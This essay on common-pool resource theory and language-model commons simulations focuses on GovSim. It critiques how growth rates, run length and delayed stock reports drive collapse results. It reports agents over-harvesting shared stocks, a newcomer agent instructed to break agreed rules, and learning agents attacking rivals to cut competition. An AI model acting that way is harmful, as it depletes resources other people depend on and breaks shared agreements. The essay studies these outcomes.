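# Resource growth, run length and the collapse of shared resources in language-model simulations

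## Shared resources that regrow, and how they collapse

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is lost to the others. Fishing grounds, pastures, groundwater basins and irrigation canals are the usual examples. Many of these resources regrow, so a group can live off one indefinitely if it takes no more than grows back, but can ruin it by taking more. Since at least the 1950s, economists, ecologists and political scientists have studied why some groups sustain their resources and others don't.

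More recently, researchers have set the same problem for groups of language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), where simulated fishers, shepherds or factory owners draw on one stock month after month. Most of the models they tried exhausted the stock in every run. That outcome reflects the models' choices, but also how fast the stock grows back, how many rounds the simulation lasts and how soon damage shows, all of which the experimenters set. Separating the effects of the models' choices from those of the settings requires a few definitions, most of them from fishery economics.

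### One lake

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom distinguished the resource system, which is a stock, from the units people take from it, which are a flow. In a fishery, the fishing ground is the stock and the tons of fish landed are the flow. On her account, a renewable resource lasts if users, on average, take units no faster than new ones replace them.

The lake in GovSim, for example, can hold at most 100 tons of fish, its carrying capacity, K. Each month, five fishers each take a catch, and the remaining fish double before the next month, up to 100 tons. The growth multiplier, g, is therefore 2.

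The sustainable harvest is the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. If the stock is S and the catch is x, the remaining fish must grow back to at least S, so g(S − x) ≥ S, and x can be at most S(1 − 1/g). With g = 2, that is half the stock, so a full lake allows 50 tons, or 10 per fisher. A lake that has shrunk to 60 tons allows only 30, and if five fishers still take 10 tons each, they leave 10 tons, which grow to 20. The sustainable harvest also depends on the multiplier, and at g = 1.25 even a full lake allows only 20 tons.

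When the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake in GovSim collapses and nobody can fish again. This threshold makes the loss permanent. Under the growth rule alone, a stock of 4 tons left unfished would double each month and return to 100 tons in five months.

### Two ways to grow

The capped multiplier is easy to explain to a player, human or otherwise, but populations seldom grow by a fixed multiple until they hit a ceiling. Fishery models more often use logistic growth. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, a review of the field, give the standard form, in which growth equals

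r × S × (1 − S/K).

Here r is the intrinsic growth rate. The first part, r × S, rises with the number of fish available to breed. The term in brackets is the share of the lake's capacity that is still free. Growth is slow when the lake is nearly empty, because there are few fish to breed, and when it is nearly full, because there is little room left.

Growth peaks when the stock, S, is half the carrying capacity, K. Apart from constants, the growth formula multiplies S by K − S. These two numbers always add up to K, so their product is largest when they are equal, at S = K/2. Growth is then r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. This is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that users can repeat forever. In a lake with a capacity of 100 tons and r = 0.4, it is 10 tons a round.

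The table compares the rules for a lake of 100 tons.

| Tons left after the harvest | Growth, doubling rule | Growth, logistic, r = 1 | Growth, logistic, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 25 | 18.75 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 75 | 25 | 18.75 | 7.5 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a logistic lake with r = 1 is almost empty, its stock nearly doubles, just as in GovSim's lake, but its best yield is 25 tons, compared with 50 in GovSim. The doubling rule is generous because users can take half the stock every month and it still grows back in full.

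Under logistic growth, a fixed catch can also be prudent or ruinous depending on the size of the stock when the users adopt it. Suppose fishers take 7.5 tons a round from the lake with r = 0.4. Growth matches that catch at two stock levels, 25 tons and 75 tons. If the fishers leave more than 25 tons in the water, the stock moves towards 75 tons and stays there. If they leave less, growth falls short of the catch by more each round, and the lake empties.

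*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the logistic rule to model a reserve of stored electricity shared by language-model agents. Its main comparison varies only one feature of the environment, r.

### Ruin as a prediction

The economist H. Scott Gordon worked out what happens when a fishery has no owner and no rules, which economists call open access. He started from fieldwork on Prince Edward Island in 1951, where lobster landings had stagnated for years while the number of traps and fishermen kept rising, according to *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2023). In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), Gordon argued that most of what people call overexploitation is a sign that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of fishing.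 Newcomers join as long as the average boat covers its costs, and they stop only when the surplus is gone. This gives a testable prediction that effort under open access should rise until profit reaches zero, with a smaller stock than a single owner would keep.

If a day's fishing catches 1% of the stock and costs as much as 0.3 tons of fish are worth, it breaks even when the stock is 30 tons. Under open access, the stock settles at that level. With logistic growth at r = 0.4, holding it there takes 28 days of fishing per round, which brings in 8.4 tons and no profit. Half the effort would hold the stock at 65 tons and bring in 9.1 tons, more than half of it profit.

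The break-even stock depends on price, cost and ease of capture, but not on the growth rate r. Slower growth therefore reduces fishing effort and the catch but leaves the lake just as depleted. Some fish remain because fishing costs something, and as that cost approaches zero, so does the break-even stock. GovSim rewards each agent by the amount it collects and charges nothing for collecting, so it lacks the cost that limits depletion in Gordon's model.

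Parent and colleagues point out that none of the five equations in Gordon's model depends on time, and that the biologist Milner Schaefer supplied the population dynamics in 1957. Once the model includes time, the growth rate matters even without rivalry. Li and colleagues note that if other investments grow faster than the fish stock, a rational sole owner may do best to sell every fish and invest the money. A slow-growing resource can therefore disappear without any free-riding.

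The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its popular name in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one animal gets all the proceeds, which Hardin values at nearly +1, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so the herder bears only a fraction of −1 (a fifth, if there are five herders). Each herder therefore keeps adding animals, and "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." Hardin's remedy is private property or something like it for food and land, and coercive laws or taxes for pollution. He predicts that users left to themselves will overuse the resource until it fails, but he does not say when. He allows that an open pasture may work tolerably for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the herds small. His claim is hard to test in an experiment of a dozen rounds, because a commons that has survived so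 far does not refute it.

Ostrom's opening chapter (1990) assigns payoffs to Hardin's story, and they show how much the outcome depends on whether the herders meet again. Two herders earn 10 each if both hold back and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. In a single round, overgrazing pays better whatever the other herder does. But if the seasons never end and any breach leads to permanent overgrazing, then by the standard condition in Li and colleagues, restraint is worthwhile whenever a herder values next season's income at 1/11 or more of this season's, as almost anyone would. The condition assumes that herders can see a breach and that there is no last season. If everyone knows which round is the last, nothing deters overgrazing in it, so the threat of overgrazing then cannot enforce restraint in the round before, and so on back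 to the first.

Ostrom replied to Hardin that people who share a pasture, unlike the prisoners in the famous dilemma, can sometimes change their situation. They may agree on quotas, watch one another and punish cheats, and so build an institution, meaning a set of rules that users know, follow and enforce. She argued that the capacity to escape the trap varies from one situation to the next, which implies that groups able to talk and make rules should often do better than groups that cannot. Laboratory evidence fits this. Ostrom reports in *Beyond Markets and States*, the published version of her 2009 Nobel lecture, that isolated, anonymous people overharvest, and that they do so less when they are allowed to talk.

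Time also matters in Ostrom's argument. She called "getting the institutions right" difficult, time-consuming and full of conflict. She expected users to learn about their resource by trial and error, with some errors amounting to disasters, and people can only learn this way if the resource survives their mistakes.

### A language model as a fisher

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. It does not simulate a lake or remember earlier months on its own. To make it an agent, experimenters write an ordinary program that simulates the lake and calls the model whenever a decision is due. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues define an agent as a decision process that receives observations from an environment and selects actions under a standing objective, where the actions change what the environment does next.

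In outline, each month in GovSim begins with the program giving every agent a text prompt that contains its role (a fisher on this lake), the rules of growth, the current stock and a memory of earlier months. Each agent's model answers privately with a number of tons to catch. The program carries out all five catches at the same time, then makes them public. Next the agents exchange messages in plain English, and the stock left in the lake doubles. Piatti and colleagues gave every agent identical instructions, worded to avoid pushing the models towards either greed or restraint.

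The experiments differ in ways that matter for any comparison with Ostrom's villagers. The agents who share the energy reserve are told to keep their own electricity running, and they cannot talk, trade or see what the others have taken. GovSim's agents can talk, but its basic month consists only of harvest, discussion and regrowth. Any rule they agree on is held as a sentence in their memories, and if one agent breaks it, the others can complain or catch more fish themselves.

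### Four durations

Whether a simulated commons survives is partly a matter of which of several things happens first.

The stock needs time to regrow. If users stop fishing when 50 tons remain, GovSim's lake is full again after one month. The logistic lake with r = 0.4 takes five rounds to get back to 90.

Overuse takes time to empty the stock. If each lake starts with 100 tons of fish and users take a fifth more than the most it can sustain, the doubling lake loses 60 tons a month and is empty in month three, while the slower lake loses 12 tons a round and its fish last until round 26.

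Users also need time to agree on rules. They have to notice the decline, work out its cause, settle who gives up what, and find out whether the others keep their word. In GovSim, the first discussion comes after the first harvest, so the first catch can be large enough to collapse the fish stock before anyone can propose a limit.

The last duration is the length of the run, which the experimenter chooses. GovSim stops after twelve months. On the slower lake, users who had overfished by the same 12 tons from the first round would still have about 60 tons of fish left at that point, and the run would count as sustained. Statisticians call such a run censored because observation ended before the collapse that the overfishing would have caused.

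## GovSim: five agents, one lake and twelve months

The five fishers in GovSim, John, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, all run on the same language model. Before every decision, Piatti and colleagues give the model a page of rules. Each fisher may catch between 0 and 100 tons a month and earns $1,000 per ton. The page includes an example of regrowth, in which the fishers take 30 tons out of 90 and the remaining 60 grow back to 100. Each fisher's stated goal is to earn as much as possible in the long run.

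In the first month, John's only memory is that the lake contains 100 tons of fish. The program prompts the model to think step by step and say how many tons John would catch. It does the same for the other four agents. If the requests add up to more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time, until the lake is empty.

A scripted "mayor" then announces what each fisher caught, and a group chat begins. Each speaker decides whether to end the conversation and, if not, who speaks next. Afterwards each agent writes down what it needs to remember for planning, and those notes go into later prompts. In one chat between GPT-4 agents who had just caught 49 tons, John warned that they were cutting it close and suggested a collective limit, and Kate proposed 40 tons a month. A quota can therefore take shape within one conversation, though it is only useful if there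 are still fish in the lake.

The fish then regrow and the next month begins. The agents don't seem to know that the simulation stops after month twelve. In the prompts in Piatti and colleagues' appendix, the fishers learn only that they will be fishing for "many months". Their memories are dated, so an agent could count how many months have passed but not how many remain. This removes one reason for overfishing, the argument that agents who know which round is last have no reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

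Twelve months is also long enough to expose steady overfishing, because doubling magnifies small mistakes. Suppose the fishers take 51 tons a month from a full lake, one ton more than it can sustain. The remaining 49 tons grow to 98 by month two. The stock then falls to 94, 86, 70 and 38 tons, and the fishers empty the lake in month six. If they started overfishing by one ton only in month eight, they would still have fish when the program stopped, but a group that takes too much every month from the start will run out well before the end. Fast growth therefore keeps the censoring problem small in GovSim.

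### Three stories with the same numbers

Piatti and colleagues also present the same game in two other scenarios, using hectares or percentage points instead of tons. In the pasture scenario, shepherds share up to 100 hectares of grass. Each flock eats one hectare a month, and the remaining grass doubles. In the pollution scenario, factory owners share a river that starts out 100% clean. Each pallet of widgets pollutes 1% of the water, and the clean share doubles by the next month.

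The lake and the pasture have the same growth rate, capacity, collapse threshold and run length, so if a model does better on the lake, the difference must come from the wording or from chance.

The team ran each model five times in each scenario. They count fifteen models, but their tables list sixteen. The models were made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba and released in 2023 or the first half of 2024. Only five of the sixteen kept a stock from collapsing for all twelve months in any run.

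| Model | Fishery, runs sustained (of 5) | Pasture | Pollution | Survival rate | Average survival, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 2 | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 | 4 | 0 | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 | 0 | 1 | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| The other eleven | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Of the 240 runs, 25 lasted all twelve months. Piatti and colleagues report that even the best model survived less than 54% of the time, but this figure averages over very different results. On the lake, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived every run. On the pasture, which uses the same arithmetic, GPT-4-turbo lost the grass in two months every time. Claude-3 Opus did better than any other model on the pasture but lost the river in the first month of every run.

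Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one quantity, fish, while the other scenarios link two, such as grass and sheep. GPT-4-turbo's results fit this explanation, but Opus sustained the pasture more often than the lake. Five runs per scenario is a small sample, and the runs are less independent than five runs with people would be, because the researchers set the models to pick the most likely next word each time. A model therefore tends to repeat itself given the same prompt, though some randomness remains.

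Survival is a poor guide to how well a group used its resource. Each fisher could catch 120 tons over twelve months without harming the lake. GPT-4o's fishers kept the lake from collapsing in every run but averaged only 71 tons each, while GPT-4-turbo's averaged 109.

All of this describes models that are now more than two years old, and some newer and smaller ones have since sustained the resource.

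### Losing everything in the first month

In 30 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, the resource collapsed after one month in every run, with an average gain of exactly 20 units per agent. Together, the five agents had taken 100 units, which is the whole stock.

Once these groups had emptied the lake, no growth rate could have restored it, because there were no fish left to multiply. Changing the length of the run would not have helped either. A different growth rate could have helped only by changing the models' first requests, for instance if a slower rate in the rules had made them more cautious. These 150 runs, well over half of the total, are evidence about the models' opening choice and almost none about how groups manage a declining resource.

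Discussion couldn't help them, since the first chat comes after the first harvest. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) point to the same cause in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*. They repeated the fishery with three runs per model and found that groups that failed had typically taken more than 70% of the stock in the first harvest, while groups that first took less than half survived.

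The risk of collapse is also higher because the five agents are copies of the same model. If one fisher takes 20 tons and the others take 10 each, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80, so a single greedy catch does limited damage. But in month one the fishers' prompts differ only in the names, so a model that answers "20" for John will probably answer "20" for the other four as well, and five catches of 20 tons empty the lake.

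Some collapses took longer. GPT-4's fishers, who kept the lake going in one run out of five, lasted 5.2 months on average and caught about 163 tons per run. The lake starts with 100 tons, so at least 63 tons must have come from regrowth. The growth rate does matter for groups like these. If fishers take 80 tons in the first month, the remaining 20 double to 40, and two more months without fishing bring the lake back to 100. Recovery would take longer if the fish grew back more slowly.

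The first month's harvest can largely determine whether a resource collapses in month two. GPT-4-turbo's shepherds took about 116 units of grass per run over their two months. If they finished off the pasture in the second month, the first harvest must have been about 84 units, which left 16 to grow to 32. Their one conversation between the two harvests did not prevent the collapse.

### Conversation and a greedy newcomer

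To measure the conversations' effect, Piatti and colleagues removed them for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. They report that over-usage, their measure of excessive catches, rose by 22%, and conclude in their abstract that communication is critical to cooperation.

The survival figures are much weaker evidence for this. Without conversation, the stock lasted about one month less on average, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Across the twelve combinations of four models and three scenarios, the silent groups lasted longer in five, less long in five and equally long in two. On the lake, no model did worse in silence, and Qwen-110B's fishers lasted 10.2 months without talking and 6.6 months when they could talk. The large losses were in the other two scenarios, where GPT-4o's factory owners lasted 9.2 months with conversation and 2.4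 without, and Claude-3 Opus's shepherds lasted 10.2 months with it and 2.3 without.

So the case for communication rests mainly on over-usage, but the paper's definition of over-usage has a problem. The printed formula counts the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainability threshold, but that threshold is a limit for the whole group. In a full lake the threshold is 50 tons, so if five fishers took 20 tons each, they would wipe out the fish and their over-usage score would be zero.

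The published over-usage figures can't have come from this formula, so survival time and total gain are safer to rely on. Llama-2-70B's fishers emptied the lake by taking 20 tons each, but their over-usage is listed as about 60%. Claude-3 Haiku's is listed as 35.71% in every one-month run, although five catches can only give a multiple of 20%. Curvo and colleagues, who used an updated copy of the GovSim code, report 100% for GPT-4o-mini, whose fishers also took 20 tons each. That suggests the code compares each catch with one fisher's share of the limit, which is 10 tons in a full lake, but it doesn't explain the 35.71%.

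Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort the agents' messages into categories. It classed 54% as negotiation, 45% as information and 1% as "relational", a category that covers both making excuses and punishing others. The labels are rough, since one of the researchers checked 100 of them by hand and agreed with 72%. The agents readily proposed quotas, and in most conversations they settled on a limit at or below the sustainable harvest. Of the parts of an institution that Ostrom describes, the agents produced the rule and the mayor provided the monitoring, but the agents almost never threatened sanctions against anyone who might break the rule.

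The newcomer experiment tested such agreements. Four agents shared the resource for three months before a fifth joined, with instructions to make money, to break rules if necessary and not to care whether any fish remained in the future. With GPT-4o, the best model in the main experiment, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% and average survival time from 9.3 to 6.6 months.

That drop amounts to three runs out of fifteen. All five fishery runs survived the newcomer, but the pasture and the river, which had survived in three of ten runs before, now failed every time. The pasture lasted 4.4 months on average and the river 3.4, so the groups had very little time to change the newcomer's behavior.

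In one fishery run, the newcomer Luke took 40 of the 80 tons caught in a month, which left 20 tons in the lake. The others objected politely, and he said he was open to a more balanced plan. Because the remaining fish double each month, a group in that position can still recover within the run.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The original four agents' prompts also gained a line about caring for their village and its people, so the newcomer wasn't the only change. For the fishery, the "before" figures in the paper match GPT-4-turbo's results, not GPT-4o's. Compared with GPT-4o's average of 71 tons per fisher, the 81 tons in the newcomer runs would be an increase.

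### Could the models not look ahead?

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to the models' inability to work out how their actions would affect the group over time. To test this, they gave each model four sets of 150 short problems and compared the scores with how long the model's groups had survived. The R² in the table is the share of the variation in survival time that a linear fit on the test scores explains.

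| What the model had to answer | R² with survival time |
|---|---|
| How much of the resource will there be next month if everyone takes a given amount? | 0.69 |
| How much would you take? | 0.92 |
| What is the most each agent can take without shrinking the stock, if all take the same? | 0.76 |
| The same question, without the assumption of equal catches | 0.82 |

These values are high, but the highest is the least informative. "How much would you take?" is almost word for word the question that the agents answer at each harvest, so it is unsurprising that models which overharvest when asked once also overharvest in the simulation. The other three tests measure something separate, but the sixteen models range from weak to strong, and stronger models tend to do better at most things. A correlation across such a group can't show that one particular skill prevents collapse.

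Individual models fit the explanation less well. On the fishery problems, Llama-3-70B calculated the sustainable catch correctly every time when it could assume equal shares, and 76% of the time when it couldn't. Yet when asked how much it would take, it chose a sustainable amount in only 4% of cases, and in the simulation its fishers emptied the lake in the first month of every run. Claude-3 Opus scored 100% and 99% on the two threshold tests for the river, but its river collapsed just as quickly. Both models were bad at predicting next month's stock (16% for Llama-3-70B on the lake and 11% for Opus on the river), which supports the researchers' view. But a model that can calculate the safe limit doesn't need a forecast to stay within it. When deciding how much to take, these two models either didn't calculate the limit or didn't act on it.

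Claude-3 Haiku got the fishery threshold right in only 9% of problems with equal shares and 3% of those without, so it may not have been able to find it at all.

The second piece of evidence is an experiment that changed the agents' prompt. Philosophers and psychologists use "universalization" to mean judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying, in effect, that if everyone takes more than a certain amount, the resource will shrink next month. The program filled in the amount.

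On average, the sentence added about 4 months of survival and 29 units of gain per agent. The averages leave out Claude-3 Opus, which was too expensive to run again. On the lake, Llama-3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B and Claude-3 Haiku went from losing everything in month one to lasting all twelve months in every run. GPT-4o and Qwen-110B now survived every run in all three scenarios. But Llama-3-70B's shepherds still used up the entire pasture in the first month.

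The difficulty is that the sentence gives the agent the sustainable limit, recalculated each month for the current stock, as well as prompting it to imagine everyone acting alike. In the researchers' printed example for the river, the limit is 10, which is one owner's share of the 50 units that a clean river can spare. An agent that copies this number will preserve the resource without moral reasoning, looking ahead or the trial and error that Ostrom expected of users.

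GPT-4o's results on the lake suggest that much of the added sentence's effect came from the number it gave for a safe catch. GPT-4o's fishers had never let the lake collapse, even without the sentence, but adding it raised their average catch from 71 tons to 117, close to the maximum of 120. A reminder to consider others is unlikely to make fishers catch more, so the increase probably came from telling them exactly how much was safe.

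Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, examined this with newer open models. They confirmed that the universalization prompt helps, but concluded that most of the improvement comes from the numerical instruction, not the principle. Prompts with explicit numbers also consistently did better than abstract ethical ones when they tried other kinds of social reasoning.

The foresight explanation is only partly right. Many of these models did not work out a safe catch on their own, and giving them the figure often fixed the problem. But the experiment doesn't show that they couldn't reason about the future, or that thinking about everyone else caused the improvement. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to test GovSim's original models with one prompt that gave only the principle and another that gave only the figure.

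### One growth rate, and an earlier commons

Piatti and colleagues describe their scenarios as simplified. They say a later version could include varying regeneration rates, sudden shocks to the stock, and changes in the reproduction rate that would force agents to revise their norms together. Their experiments all use the doubling rule, so the survival rates above are for a resource that grows back from half to full in a single month. These rates can't show how the same agents would manage a slower one.

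An earlier simulation shows that results can depend heavily on when researchers measure them. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) used agents that start by acting at random and gradually learn whatever earns them reward. GovSim follows their approach to measuring group outcomes. The agents collected apples on a map where apples regrow faster if others are nearby, and never regrow in a patch that has been picked clean. After about 1,000 steps the map reset and a new episode began. For roughly the first 900 episodes the agents were too unskilled to do much damage. Then they became efficient pickers and stripped the map in each episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose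 slightly above its original level. A study that stopped at episode 1,100 would have found the collapse and missed the recovery. The agents could learn from hundreds of collapses because each reset restored the apples, whereas a GovSim group that empties its lake gets no second attempt. They recovered without making any agreement, by learning to hit one another with a beam that removes an agent from the game for 25 steps, which left fewer pickers at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents' harvesting was much less sustainable.

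## The same lake with slower growth, longer runs and late reports

GovSim's growth rule is simple enough to work through on paper with the other growth rates and sudden shocks that Piatti and colleagues left to later versions. This shows what the settings can do on their own, but it is not an experiment, because it replaces the language models with imaginary fishers who follow one fixed habit. Real agents might drop the habit when they see the stock fall.

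### Steady overfishing

Suppose the fishers start with a full lake and take the same amount every month. The most a full lake can sustain is K(1 − 1/g), and they take (1 + e) times that, where e is a small excess (0.1 for 10%).

Growth would exactly replace this catch if the lake held (1 + e)K tons, which is more than fits. A full lake is eK tons short of that level, and each month the shortfall grows by the factor g. After n months the stock is therefore

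(1 + e)K − eKgⁿ.

The lake collapses when the stock drops below the threshold C. That happens in the first whole month after

n = ln[(1 + e − C/K)/e] / ln g.

With a 10% excess and GovSim's threshold of 5 tons in 100, the term in square brackets is 1.05/0.1, or 10.5. When the fish stock doubles each month, the fishers take 55 tons a month, n is 3.4, and the lake collapses in month 4. If the stock grows by only 10% a month (g = 1.1), the same 10% excess means a catch of 10 tons a month, and the lake lasts until month 25.

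| Catch above the sustainable level | Month of collapse, g = 2 | g = 1.3 | g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 12 | 32 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 20% | 3 | 7 | 19 |
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 8 |

If the group overfishes by 10%, the slowest-growing lake still holds about 79 tons after twelve months. GovSim would record that run as a survival, with the same survival time as a run without overfishing.

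The formula also gives the smallest steady excess that ruins a lake within twelve months. At g = 1.1 it is 44%, so a group could overfish by 40% every month and the lake would still survive the run. A twelve-month run is therefore hardly a test of steady overfishing at that growth rate. The threshold falls to about 4% at g = 1.3. On the doubling lake it is 0.02%, or 12 kilograms a month, which makes the same run a very strict test, although GovSim counts only whole tons.

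The multiplier affects only the speed of the collapse. Lakes are easier to compare by their doubling time, the time the fish need to double when nobody catches them and they have plenty of room to grow. The doubling time is 1 month at g = 2, 2.6 months at g = 1.3 and 7.3 months at g = 1.1. With a 10% excess, each of these lakes lasts 3.4 doubling times. GovSim's twelve months cover twelve doubling times on the original lake, but fewer than two on the slowest one.

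All this assumes that the fishers never adjust their catch. If they recalculated the sustainable harvest each month and exceeded it by 10%, their catch would shrink along with the stock. The doubling lake would then lose a tenth of its fish each month, hold 28 tons after a year and collapse in month 29. A lake with g = 1.1 would lose 1% a month and collapse after almost 25 years. So even in GovSim's fast-growing lake, a group can overfish for a year without causing a collapse, provided the excess catch stays proportional to the remaining stock.

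Under logistic growth, a fixed excess catch takes even longer to become obvious. On the logistic lake with r = 0.4, fishers who take 11 tons a round, a tenth above the maximum sustainable yield, run out of fish in round 40. Under GovSim's capped rule, a lake with the same 40% monthly growth at low stocks would collapse in month 7 if fishers exceeded its maximum sustainable yield by the same proportion. The logistic lake lasts longer because growth near half capacity replaces nearly the whole catch, so the stock declines very slowly for many rounds.

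### When the fishers need a fixed amount

So far the fishers on a slow lake have taken less because they based their catch on what the lake could sustain. People who fish to eat can't always do that. Suppose the group needs 35 tons a month whatever the growth rate. The doubling lake can supply 50 tons a month, so it never runs out. At g = 1.1 the stock falls from 100 tons to 71.5, then 40, then less than 6, and the fishers take what remains in month 4.

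The multiplier would have to be at least 1.54 for the lake to supply 35 tons indefinitely. Slow growth makes a collapse harder to detect if the catch scales with the sustainable level, but makes it happen sooner if the catch depends on need. A researcher who slows the growth rate could report either effect without saying which way of setting the catch the agents' instructions encourage.

The figure of 35 tons comes from a GovSim variant in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). Each of its five agents needs seven units a round. An agent that falls short must draw on its savings, and once those run out it leaves the simulation for good. The fish double in every version, but the lake's capacity differs. It stays at 100 in the standard version, declines to 65 in a harder one, and to 56 in one where the lake alone can't support the agents.

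In the version that declines to 65, whether the group can survive depends on the run length. By the end, the sustainable harvest is 32.5 units a round, less than the 35 that the five agents need. The researchers set the early surplus so that supply averages exactly 35 units a round over the run, which lasts at most twelve rounds. If the run continued at a capacity of 65, the lake would supply 2.5 units too few in every further round and could feed only four of the agents.

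### Old readings of the stock

GovSim's agents know how many fish are in the lake before each harvest. People who harvest real resources often rely on a count that is months or years old. Suppose disease kills 40 tons of fish in a full lake just before month one. The fishers try to take only the sustainable share of the stock, but they calculate that share from an old count.

With an up-to-date count, the doubling lake is safe. The fishers see 60 tons and take 30, and the remaining 30 grow back to 60. With a count one month old, they still see 100 tons when the lake holds 60, so they take 50. The remaining 10 tons grow to 20. In month two they see 60 tons and ask for 30, which is more than the lake holds, so they take all the remaining fish.

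The same delay barely matters at g = 1.1. When the count is one month old, each month's fall in the stock is (g − 1) times the previous month's fall. On the slow lake, the stock falls by 40 tons, then 4, then 0.4, and settles just below 56. On the doubling lake, g − 1 equals 1, so the stock falls by the same amount every month. Even if the first loss were only 10 tons, the lake would lose another 10 every month and be empty in month nine.

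An older count can still ruin the slow lake.

| Age of the count, g = 1.1 | What happens after the stock drops to 60 tons |
|---|---|
| 1 month | settles at 56 tons |
| 3 months | settles at 43 tons |
| 5 months | settles at 20 tons |
| 6 months | collapses in month 20 |
| 7 months | collapses in month 12 |

At this growth rate, the stock takes about seven months to double, compared with one month on GovSim's lake. As a rough rule, the lake is safe if (g − 1) times the age of the count in months is clearly smaller than the share of the stock that survived the shock, which is 0.6 here. A report can therefore be dangerously late for one resource but adequate for another that grows more slowly.

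A much older model also multiplies growth rate by delay. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson changed the logistic equation so that crowding slows growth only after a delay. The population settles at its equilibrium if the growth rate multiplied by the delay is less than π/2, about 1.57, and swings up and down indefinitely if the product is above that value. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hutchinson equation* gives this condition for the growth rate alone, because its unit of time is the delay, the age at which females mature.

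For a long time, the evidence that every population below the limit settles down was partly numerical. The mathematician Edward Maitland Wright proved this for values up to 3/2 and conjectured that it held for the rest of the range, but his conjecture remained unproven for more than 60 years. According to *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian* (2025), proofs now cover the whole range.

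The limit of π/2 doesn't apply to GovSim's lake, because Hutchinson's equation has no fishers and puts the delay in the population's own growth. The fishers above act on late information, and a delay of one doubling time was enough to ruin them, whereas Hutchinson's limit corresponds to 2.3 doubling times. The approximation in the encyclopedia entry implies that at a product of 2.5 the population peaks at almost five times its equilibrium and then falls to well under 1% of it. The population always recovers in Hutchinson's equation, but in GovSim a lake counts as lost at 5%.

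No published commons experiment appears to have varied the age of the stock reports given to language-model agents to see when a regrowing resource collapses. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) comes closest, but it studies computer servers. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. Server A was down for two rounds and then could process six jobs a round, while server B could process two a round throughout. The shared status report was two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered.

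In one test, the researchers' program first sent every agent to B for two rounds and then let the remaining twelve choose. Agents given only the basic instructions, or those plus a reminder of when the report's figures dated from, never tried A in 1,152 decisions. Adding a 69-word description of how A could recover led agents to try it, but mainly when the report also gave each server's figures their own timestamp and labeled them as delayed. Under those conditions, 99% of the agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A and overcrowded it, and in 11 of 12 groups nobody used B.

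For a fishery, this suggests that dating the stock count may not be enough to stop agents from treating it as current, and that they may also need to know what could have changed since. The crowding is relevant too, because agents running on the same model tend to act on the same report in the same way, as the fishers in the calculation do. But the agents in this study erred by using too little rather than too much. A server that turns jobs away also has its full capacity again in the next round, while an overfished lake starts the next round with its stock still reduced.

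Late reports can also lead users to blame each other for natural losses. Li and colleagues note that permanent retaliation is a fragile strategy when users can't see clearly what others do, because they may mistake a natural dip in the resource for cheating and stop cooperating for good. In GovSim, the mayor prevents this by announcing every catch. If the announcements came several months late, the fishers would have to guess whether the missing 40 tons had died of disease or been caught by a neighbor.

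Such an experiment would also need to separate a response to late damage from a general drift in behavior. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) shows one way to do this. It tests agents that run simulated businesses, where some mistakes lose them customers later. It measures how much an agent increases its protection of orders against shortfalls from day 14 to day 88 of a quarter, and compares that with the same model's behavior in quarters without customer loss. If an agent's caution grew by the same amount in both kinds of quarter, the increase would not be a response to losing customers.

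### How the length of a run changes what pays

Run length also affects what a self-interested agent should do. Emptying a full lake brings in 100 tons, which equals g/(g − 1) months of the largest sustainable catch, or 2 months on the doubling lake and 11 months at g = 1.1. On the slower lake, a group that takes everything in the first month catches 100 tons, while a group that takes the largest sustainable catch for twelve months gets 109 tons and leaves the lake full. The same twelve months of sustainable fishing on the doubling lake bring in 600 tons.

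GovSim's efficiency score has the same problem. The score is a group's total catch divided by twelve months of the sustainable harvest from a full lake, capped at 100%. Groups that emptied the doubling lake in the first month scored 17%, but the same behavior on the slower lake would score about 92%.

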